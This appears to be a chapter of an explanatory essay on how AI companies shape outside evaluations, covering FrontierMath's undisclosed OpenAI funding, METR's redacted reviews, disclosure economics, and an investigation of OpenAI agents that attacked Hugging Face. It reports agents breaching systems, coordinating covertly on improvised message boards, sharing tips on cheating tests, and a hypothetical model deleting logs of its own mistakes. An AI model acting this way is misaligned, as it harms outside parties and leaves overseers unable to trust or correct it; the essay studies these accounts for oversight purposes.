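Evaluators accept these drawbacks partly because discretion helps them get access. In an online comment about an agreement signed on leaving OpenAI, Barnes expressed a desire to be known for keeping such promises, so that AI companies would trust Barnes with confidential information. In the same comment, Barnes listed confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to safety criticism of AI companies, because they rule out any criticism based on what someone saw inside.

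Barnes, METR's founder, had also promised not to disparage OpenAI, in an agreement that was itself secret. Barnes told AXRP that this promise mattered only for criticism based on public information, since NDAs already covered the rest. Barnes had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism. On a stricter reading, the promise and the NDAs together would have barred Barnes from almost any criticism of OpenAI.

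The case for uniform silence is strongest when it protects the identity of an unreleased model and its developer. The public usually loses little by learning these facts after the launch, and an evaluator that revealed them early might get no more models to test. The evaluator could still disclose, some time after each launch, whether it had early access. Observers would then know more about its usual arrangements, but could not be sure whether it had access to the next model.

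This argument does not apply to facts about who pays for a test or who owns its questions. Readers need those facts to interpret every result, and an evaluator can usually disclose them without revealing anything about an unreleased model. METR, for example, says publicly that it takes no money from AI companies, but refuses to say whose models it is testing. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, kept such facts from the public in 2024.

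### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It kept the problems unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. Epoch said that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them (Fortune, 2025). On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25%. Until that day, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

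Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. After an Epoch contractor complained online that Epoch had not told them, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave a fuller account in January 2025.

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Apart from a planned set of 50, it had access to both the problems and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received before the o3 announcement in December. Epoch then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not explain until January who owned the problems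 or who could see the solutions.

The contract explains only part of this silence. Besiroglu said it barred Epoch AI from revealing who funded the work and that OpenAI had access to the problems. But Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, but not systematically and without naming the company. That alone would have let a mathematician who did not want to help any AI company decline to contribute. Besiroglu also conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors.

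The first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. An explicit refusal to comment would have misled people less, because someone who hears "no comment" knows there may be something to find out.

The missing facts mattered for judging o3's score, because OpenAI had run the test itself on problems it owned and whose answers it could see. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model independently. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but without the missing facts, people who saw the 25% figure in December had no obvious reason to wait for a second test.

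Epoch's remedy was the set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was no real safeguard, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the questions in advance. Other developers would not see the questions at all. Romer's objection is sound, and withholding the questions too would have been safer, though he gave no evidence that OpenAI intended to pay for solutions.

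Romer also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch test o3 independently. Epoch had said it was free to test any model, and it now publishes results from its own runs on the private problems. With these runs, readers don't need to trust a developer's own scoring, but OpenAI still has the advantage of having seen many of the problems.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they take part, and to disclose both to the public. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a results page updated in June 2026, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

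Epoch also changed the terms for a later benchmark of unsolved research problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the launch post for the pilot version, names the funder, Schmidt Sciences, in its first line. Epoch sells access to the programs that check the answers, and committed to offering it uniformly and giving no buyer exclusive rights. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the new benchmark, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026. OpenAI therefore still helps pay for Epoch's mathematics tests, but contributors and readers can now take that into account.

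## What can a reader conclude from a report the company could edit or stop?

A reader who doubted OpenAI's FrontierMath score could wait for Epoch AI to run the test. Few evaluations of unreleased models get a second test, so readers usually have only the evaluator's report, and the company has often had some power over it. METR's reports since August 2025 are the best evidence of how companies use that power, because METR describes the terms it worked under for each one.

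Companies have had different degrees of control over METR's reports. OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on its models before they were published. Anthropic had a similar right over METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but it let METR say publicly whether the passages Anthropic had cut from those risk reports should be secret. For a May 2026 report on four companies, METR didn't need anyone's approval, though each company could remove its own non-public information or withdraw from the project without an announcement.

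### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment. METR had removed details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

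The checklist of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, because METR cannot test them itself, probably matters most to readers. For example, a low score means little if the developer has trained the model to hide what it can do. In November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR noted that it had assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

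One answer in that summary gives readers almost no information. METR had projected, on deliberately aggressive assumptions, that by April 2026 OpenAI's models might complete half of all software tasks that take a person 13 hours and 25 minutes. It then adopted a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the kinds of catastrophe it was studying. The summary states only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to the assumptions behind that ceiling. METR believes this information justifies the ceiling. A reader can follow the projection and see that METR added a margin, but cannot judge whether the margin is large enough.

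When METR writes that a redaction did not change its conclusions, it means that it reached the same view whether or not the redacted material was published. We would expect this, because METR had already seen the material. But the redaction may remove readers' only means of checking the conclusion.

OpenAI's review had a more noticeable effect on another METR report. In October 2025, METR (2025) described its review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. In one of the urgent ones, METR asked for clear criteria for when a model's dangerous abilities reach the level OpenAI calls "High". OpenAI answered that it used a holistic process. It later said it had set internal thresholds in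 advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

METR's account of this exchange originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. METR removed it and told readers, describing the removal as a material edit that did not change METR's conclusions. Readers therefore know that METR thought the draft was relevant to a criticism of OpenAI, but they cannot tell whether the final paper was vaguer than the draft or just different. METR kept the criticism itself, which was that OpenAI had published no clear criteria.

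OpenAI still held its right of approval in June 2026, when METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR had published the four-company report without any such approval a month earlier. METR says it kept its conclusions in all these cases. But its evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were broadly reassuring about catastrophic risk, so they don't show what OpenAI would do if METR reported that a model was too dangerous to release.

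### Reviews that judge the company's own redactions

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the full and redacted versions and asked for public comment on the argument and the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions on four criteria. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same criteria to a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

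| Criterion | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic redact, and how much? | Relatively little: technical details of training, data filtering, differences between models, and the state of internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification: does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave? | Yes. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity. | Largely. METR would have described one of the reasons differently. |
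| Balance: do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost. |
| Materiality: do the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Two sets of details were material to METR's assessment. | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions. |

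METR compared Anthropic's labels for its redactions with the hidden text, which readers of the redacted report cannot do. In March it found that one passage redacted to protect intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had redacted another passage for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. These corrections are small, but a company can less easily misuse labels that it expects someone to check.

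The material redactions in October concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, after adjusting for better methods, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic used this information to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR agreed that the details should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and the final report told readers that METR had received an estimate. METR could not directly verify that estimate, so readers who relied on METR were also relying on Anthropic.

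Access to private material still improved the public report. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic could also edit METR's reviews. It changed nothing in October. In March METR rephrased one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the published version, METR still disputes Anthropic's claim that the models were similar enough for the older one's behaviour to be reassuring about the newer one, but does not describe the changes. Other unflattering details stayed in, including METR's report that Anthropic had privately admitted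 to methodological problems in one of its experiments.

In 2026 Anthropic could veto the reviews, but it let METR say publicly, at any stage, that a review was under way. That permission makes a veto riskier for the company, because people who have heard about a review can ask why it never appeared. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and had written that none of them believed the model met its threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and published that fact. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without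 redactions.

This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto just to avoid criticism. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. The episode therefore does not show how Anthropic would have treated METR's review if METR had disagreed about the risk itself.

A company can also get a more favorable review by fixing the faults the reviewer finds. An early version of the October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. Such revisions are one of the main benefits of a review, but someone who reads only the last version will overestimate the company's first attempt. In 2026 METR began publishing an original and an updated review together. The March update drops six minor and two significant issues. METR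 (2026) recommended that readers use the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. The original is also a better guide to how much to trust the next risk report, especially if no outsider reviews it.

The four criteria have a serious gap. They apply only to passages that a company has written and then redacted, so a report with no visible redactions can withhold more than a report with five. In March, METR did not consider whether Anthropic's report should have included other things that Anthropic had told it privately. The report that METR reviewed in May contained no redactions, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and the staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

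### Four companies and no veto

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft, explicitly as a notice and not as a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

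No company could block the public report or insist on a different conclusion, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies could still redact any non-public information about themselves or have METR present it without naming them. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that the report left out several interesting details supporting its main claims without noting their removal.

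METR also chose on its own to leave out the weak and marginal criticisms mentioned earlier, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It stood by its published claims and conclusions.

METR describes a filter for unflattering claims but mentions none for flattering ones. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normally good editing, but if an evaluator demands better evidence for criticism than for praise, its report will make companies look somewhat better than the evidence does. The effect on METR's main conclusion is probably small, since the omitted claims had little to do with it. The effect is larger for readers with other questions, such as a customer who wants to know which of the four companies is most careful.

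A reader can reasonably believe that METR holds the views it published. That is a strong advantage over a report that needs approval, where the reader must also trust the company not to have suppressed a different view. But the report may not include everything unfavourable that METR knew.

### The redaction summary statement

METR tries to deal with missing evidence by publishing a redaction summary statement, in which it says whether anything important to its conclusions was removed without being noted. In the one at the top of the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR states that, apart from what the report notes, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

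Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is safe, but the company has removed the description of a test the model failed. An honest evaluator that thinks the test is important must either note the redaction or leave out its conclusion. Either way, readers learn that they should be more careful, which is more useful than a general warning that companies could redact the report.

This is weak because the evaluator alone decides what is important, which METR itself called a subjective judgement. Readers cannot check that judgement without seeing the redacted passage. The company has an interest in persuading the evaluator that a passage is minor, and the evaluator may want to agree, because a qualified statement makes its own report less convincing and may annoy the company.

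Importance also depends on the question. In the earlier invented example, a model deletes log entries about its own mistakes in 4 of 50 runs. An evaluator asking whether the model could cause a catastrophe might sincerely consider this unimportant, because the model is too weak to do much damage. A bank planning to let the model keep financial records would disagree. The evaluator could leave the deletions out and still publish a truthful statement, since they were unimportant to its conclusions.

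Small redactions can also matter together. If a company removes ten examples, the evaluator may be right that no single one would change its mind, but a reader who saw all ten might notice a pattern or have more confidence in the conclusion. The statement also does not cover claims the evaluator dropped before the company asked it to, or evidence the company never showed it.

Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data over about 11 weeks so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, discloses in its opening paragraph that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings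 depended significantly on the redacted material. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates.

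Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about what it meant. Redactions do the most harm in such cases, because experts could reasonably disagree and readers have to rely on one organisation's judgement without being able to form their own. Readers would lose little if the evidence clearly pointed one way, since any competent evaluator would reach the same conclusion.

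Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. The second reason is stronger than commercial secrecy alone, because publication could cause the harm that the evaluation exists to prevent. It justifies hiding the methods that produced the speedup, but it is a less convincing reason to hide the size of the speedup, unless the figures would reveal the methods.

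METR could partly correct the public record on the size of the speedup from AI because it had read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

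Neither version was false, but the public one left out the uncertainty. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not see most of the evidence, but they learned in which direction METR thought the company's account was skewed. METR could not have told them this if it had been allowed to publish only facts the company approved, without its own opinion of them.

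### What to infer when no bad report appears

The cases so far all involve published reports. The right to stop a report, or to leave an evaluation before it ends, also affects what people should conclude when nothing is published.

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators examine 1,000 companies and 20% of them have a serious problem. The evaluators detect 70% of real problems and never raise a false alarm. They therefore find the problem at 140 of the 200 companies that have one and miss it at the other 60. The remaining 800 companies have no serious problem.

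If nobody can stop a report, the public hears about all 140. That leaves 860 companies without a bad report, including the 60 whose problems the evaluators missed. The chance that a given company in this group has a serious problem is 60 in 860, or about 7%. Not having a bad report lowers the estimate from 20% to about 7%, which is useful reassurance.

If companies have a right of silent exit and 60% of those with a bad finding use it, 84 of the 140 withdraw and the public hears about only 56. That leaves 944 companies without a bad report, of which 144, or about 15%, have a problem. The absence of a bad report is now much weaker evidence that a company has no problem, even though the evaluators were just as skilled.

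Finally, suppose that evaluators announce every withdrawal, and that 5% of sound companies also withdraw, perhaps because the work takes too much staff time. The public then sees 124 withdrawals, 84 by companies with a bad finding and 40 by sound ones, so a company that withdraws has about a 68% chance of having a serious problem. Companies can no longer hide a bad finding by withdrawing, because the withdrawal is itself a warning. It isn't proof of a problem, since almost a third of the companies that withdrew are sound. The warning would also be weaker if sound companies withdrew more often. If 20% of them did, the chance of a serious problem would fall to 34%.

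Editing can have the same effect as silent exit. If companies could soften 84 of the 140 bad findings until the reports looked clean, the chance of a serious problem after a clean report would again be 15%. A reliable redaction summary statement would undo most of that effect. If evaluators used it to flag nine in ten of those edits, the chance after a clean, unqualified report would be about 8%. If they flagged none because they sincerely thought the edits unimportant, the chance would stay at 15%.

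The 15% figure for silent exit applies only when the public cannot tell a company that withdrew from one that received a clean result. The *Frontier Risk Report* named its four participants, so readers know that they stayed until the end. Silent exit may still have influenced what METR wrote about them, since a company could leave at any time before it approved the disclosure of its non-public information, and METR had reason to keep it from leaving. But silent exit mainly limits what readers can infer about other companies. If a fifth developer had joined and then left after a bad finding, METR could not have revealed it, and the public report could have looked the same.

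There is a reasonable case for allowing silent exit. METR was asking four competitors to try an untested process, and some might have refused to join if leaving would have embarrassed them. In the invented example, the public sees 56 bad reports with silent exit. A rule against stopping reports would produce 140 if every company still took part, but fewer than 56 if more than 60% refused to join. That threshold assumes companies with and without problems are equally likely to refuse. Companies that suspect they have a problem would probably refuse more often, so the public could see fewer than 56 bad reports even if less than 60% of companies refused.

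A company that withdraws also learns what the evaluator found and can fix it. Letting a company withdraw silently is therefore easier to defend in a pilot, where the main aim is to learn how to evaluate companies, than in a system the public relies on for warnings.

### Why silence is often weak evidence

Economists have studied the same problem in markets. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) consider a seller who can prove how good a product is but may choose to say nothing. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each seller knows its own score. If all stay silent, buyers expect the average, 50, so sellers above 50 gain by revealing their scores. Once they do, buyers expect only 25 from those still silent, so sellers between 25 and 50 reveal theirs too. This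 continues until only the very worst have no reason to speak, and buyers can safely assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

If AI evaluations worked like this, no law would have to force companies to publish them, because every company with a tolerable result would publish it to avoid suspicion. But the argument rests on the strong assumptions that sellers can prove their scores at no cost and that buyers know the sellers have scores to reveal.

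In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption. In his model, a manager sometimes has no news, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no news or is hiding it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and benefit from the doubt.

In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose that half the sellers do not know their scores and so cannot reveal them. Buyers cannot tell these sellers, whose scores average 50, from those hiding a low score. A seller that knows its score therefore stays silent if the score is lower than what buyers expect of silent sellers on average. This cut-off is 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*), where *q* is the share of sellers who do not know their scores. It is about 41 when *q* is one half and about 24 when *q* is one tenth. It reaches zero, as Grossman and Milgrom found, only when every seller knows its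 score and buyers are aware of that.

A company that enters an evaluation in secret has the same advantage as Dye's manager, because if it leaves after a bad finding, outsiders cannot tell it from a company that never took part. The next table shows the chance that a company with no published result has a serious problem. It keeps the earlier assumptions, including the 5% of sound companies that withdraw, but supposes that evaluators publish results only for companies that finish. It also assumes that companies with and without serious problems are equally likely to begin an evaluation.

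| Chance that the company began an evaluation | Chance of a serious problem if no result appears |
|---|---|
| 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 21% |

If the public knows that an evaluation began, a missing result is alarming. Even a small doubt about whether it began makes the missing result much less alarming, and if few companies take part, a missing result barely moves the estimate from the original 20%. Keeping the relationship between company and evaluator confidential can therefore hide a bad result, even if the contract doesn't mention results.

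In 2026, Anthropic gave METR permission to say that a review was under way. This addresses the problem without revealing the company's trade secrets, and it moves readers from the lower rows of the table towards the top one. But it works only if the evaluator announces the review before anyone knows the result. If the evaluator waits until a review is going well, the public has no way to notice the reviews that went badly.

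Silence tells a reader less when disclosure could reveal trade secrets. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a company loses nothing by disclosing, but a developer with a good result may keep quiet if the evidence would help its rivals. Silence about training methods is therefore weak evidence of a problem. Trade secrecy is a less plausible reason for not saying whether an evaluation took place or whether the company withdrew, especially once the model is on sale.

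A regular schedule would also help, because people notice when an expected report does not appear. METR said in May 2026 that it tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise late in the year. If one of the original participants were missing from the second report, readers would know which company to ask about it, even though they could not tell whether it had refused to join or had left after a bad finding.

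## What did the Hugging Face investigation show about access and editing?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Three outside researchers then went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. On August 26 they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), along with the terms they had worked under, a timeline of the data they received and an account of OpenAI's edits.

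### The terms

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. METR had published similar versions of six of these a day earlier, in a proposal for investigating such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the question about the test.

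METR had also proposed asking whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left these questions out, although METR regarded the link between an agent's motives and its training as central, according to The Decoder. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, which limited the investigators almost entirely to reporting on the agents.

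OpenAI set the investigation's date range, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the material dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI said a model had first gained administrator access to one of its systems on June 26, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. These are reasonable limits for a study of that attack. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes unauthorised communication among agents from May onwards, and a breach of OpenAI's own research systems in the week after July 13. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra about the case, considered that later breach the most concerning part.

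OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its account of the whole period. The METR and Redwood team had no mandate to confirm that account and did not see it before publication. OpenAI did read the team's drafts, and according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the team's work informed OpenAI's own analysis.

The dates also limited how the investigators used material they already had. OpenAI gave them a copy of messages the agents had exchanged, with entries up to July 19, but they left activity after July 13 out of their graphs because it was out of scope.

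About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could still read what the agents had done, but this sensible precaution prevented important experiments, such as changing one instruction and running the model again to see whether it still joined the attack.

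The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. They estimated that this use was worth about $400,000. They also asked to speak to OpenAI researchers who were studying the incident, and talked to nine of them in some depth.

### Two days became six

The investigation was originally planned to take two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and chain of thought. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the main collection of messages, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the data were.

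On August 3 they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it as long as they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything, and invited them back to study what they already had. During this visit, they learned that OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet domain. They also found a way to estimate how much was missing.

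The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. Even six is far too few for a nearly complete dataset. If the transcripts had covered 90% of such messages, a random sample of 15 would produce six matches or fewer only about three times in a million.

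OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

By then the investigators had submitted another draft, in which they warned that they might be missing important events. On August 12, OpenAI told them it had collected a more complete set and invited them back again. This time they specified beforehand what they would need to verify that the set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it. The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, including some they had already seen. OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message collection.

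| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators knew about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | They could not tell how much was missing. |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Most of the activity related to the attack was missing. |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | They had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message collection from July 7 to 13. |

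The last figure came from a new sample of 100 messages. The investigators found the exact action that produced 93 of them and identified an agent that wrote or probably wrote another six. Most of what was still missing came from gaps within individual transcripts.

The extra data changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. Cotra told Patel that they worked out the full story only on the last visit. Before then, they knew that the agents gave each other instructions, but could not tell how much of this was effective coordination and how much was play-acting. They had also mistaken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in a project. It was part of the name of an agent that directed much of the others' work. An honest and careful report published after the first two days could still have missed much of what happened.

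### How an evaluator can discover a gap

The check worked because the investigators had two records of the same events. They could use the messages to identify which agents should appear in the transcripts. With only the 285 transcripts, which were long and genuine, they would have had little way of telling that most of the activity was elsewhere.

This gives evaluators a practical reason to ask for a second source of data, even if it seems to duplicate the first. They should also ask how the company selected the data. OpenAI searched for signs of intrusion, which was a natural way to find attackers quickly, and there is no evidence that it intended to hide anything. But such a search would tend to miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways or had refused to take part, so it could have misled the investigators.

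Even the better check was limited, because OpenAI also supplied the message collection. The agents had communicated elsewhere too. OpenAI estimated that the main collection held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the system in question. What the investigators knew was consistent with this estimate, but they had not examined it carefully.

Comparing records could not help with subjects that the agreement excluded. One was whether the July incident was part of a wider pattern, so the investigators were not in a position to look for cases like the one Nolan (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. According to that report, OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees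 said they had known for weeks.

Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended since at least May to set up improvised message boards, which the investigators reported in a footnote of their August report. Employees can mention things an evaluator did not know existed and so would probably not have requested, which is a strong reason not to restrict an outside investigation to documents.

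### More data than people could read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators could read only small parts themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they expected that others remained.

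GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to say that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They did not catch it lying, but said they were not confident they would have. Using a rival's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided both problems, if it was capable enough.

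OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could analyse the data. It first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. They eventually searched the whole dataset for 12 types of behaviour. If we assume an average of five million tokens per transcript, 12 passes through 1,300 transcripts would take about 33 hours at the original limit and a little over three at the final one. Each visit lasted only two days, so the original limit would have made much of the work impractical. Even at the higher speed, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from some of the searches.

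A company could hand over all the data an evaluator requested and still prevent a thorough investigation by allowing too little time or computing power to examine it. In this case OpenAI increased both, but the investigators depended on its willingness to do so.

### What OpenAI removed and what it asked to change

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information. During August it received six versions of the report and responded with four rounds of feedback or redactions.

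The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They marked every paraphrase and added a second mark where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

Readers can compare one of the investigators' paraphrases with what appears to be the original, because OpenAI published that passage in its own account on the same day. The agent had written "Could inspect commit history around fix for adjacent dangerous bugs, help peer", and then considered what the "collective" might gain. In the investigators' paraphrase, the agent considers helping "another agent" and saving "other agents' time". The paraphrase is fair, but it loses the words "peer" and "collective", which are evidence of how the agent saw its relationship to the other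 agents. The loss did little harm here, since the investigators quoted similar language elsewhere. Readers have to trust the paraphrase for the passages that OpenAI did not publish.

OpenAI used this quotation itself, so it is hard to believe that the wording of every paraphrased passage was secret. OpenAI might have worried that a large collection of passages would reveal more about its model than any single one, but a hundred short quotations would not obviously help a rival much more than thirty. A company could protect its secrets more precisely by identifying the sensitive passages and letting the evaluator quote the rest.

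OpenAI also removed some figures about the amount of data, some technical details of the investigators' methods, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The training context is probably the most serious loss for readers, because it bears on whether other models are likely to behave the same way. OpenAI did say in its own account that unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, but the METR and Redwood team had not been asked to check that explanation.

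The investigators wrote that they had also corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but they did not list these changes. Their redaction summary statement covers important information that OpenAI removed, but a finding that stays in a report can attract less attention if it moves to a later page or its wording becomes milder. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier had gone through OpenAI's approval without any change of tone at OpenAI's request.

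Some of the feedback surely improved the report. OpenAI's researchers knew their systems better than visitors who had spent six days with the data, and an outside reviewer would also have suggested changes to structure and clarity. But unlike an outside reviewer, OpenAI had an interest in how serious the incident sounded. Without the earlier drafts, readers cannot tell which edits improved the report and which mainly helped OpenAI.

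The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future. They said these considerations had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

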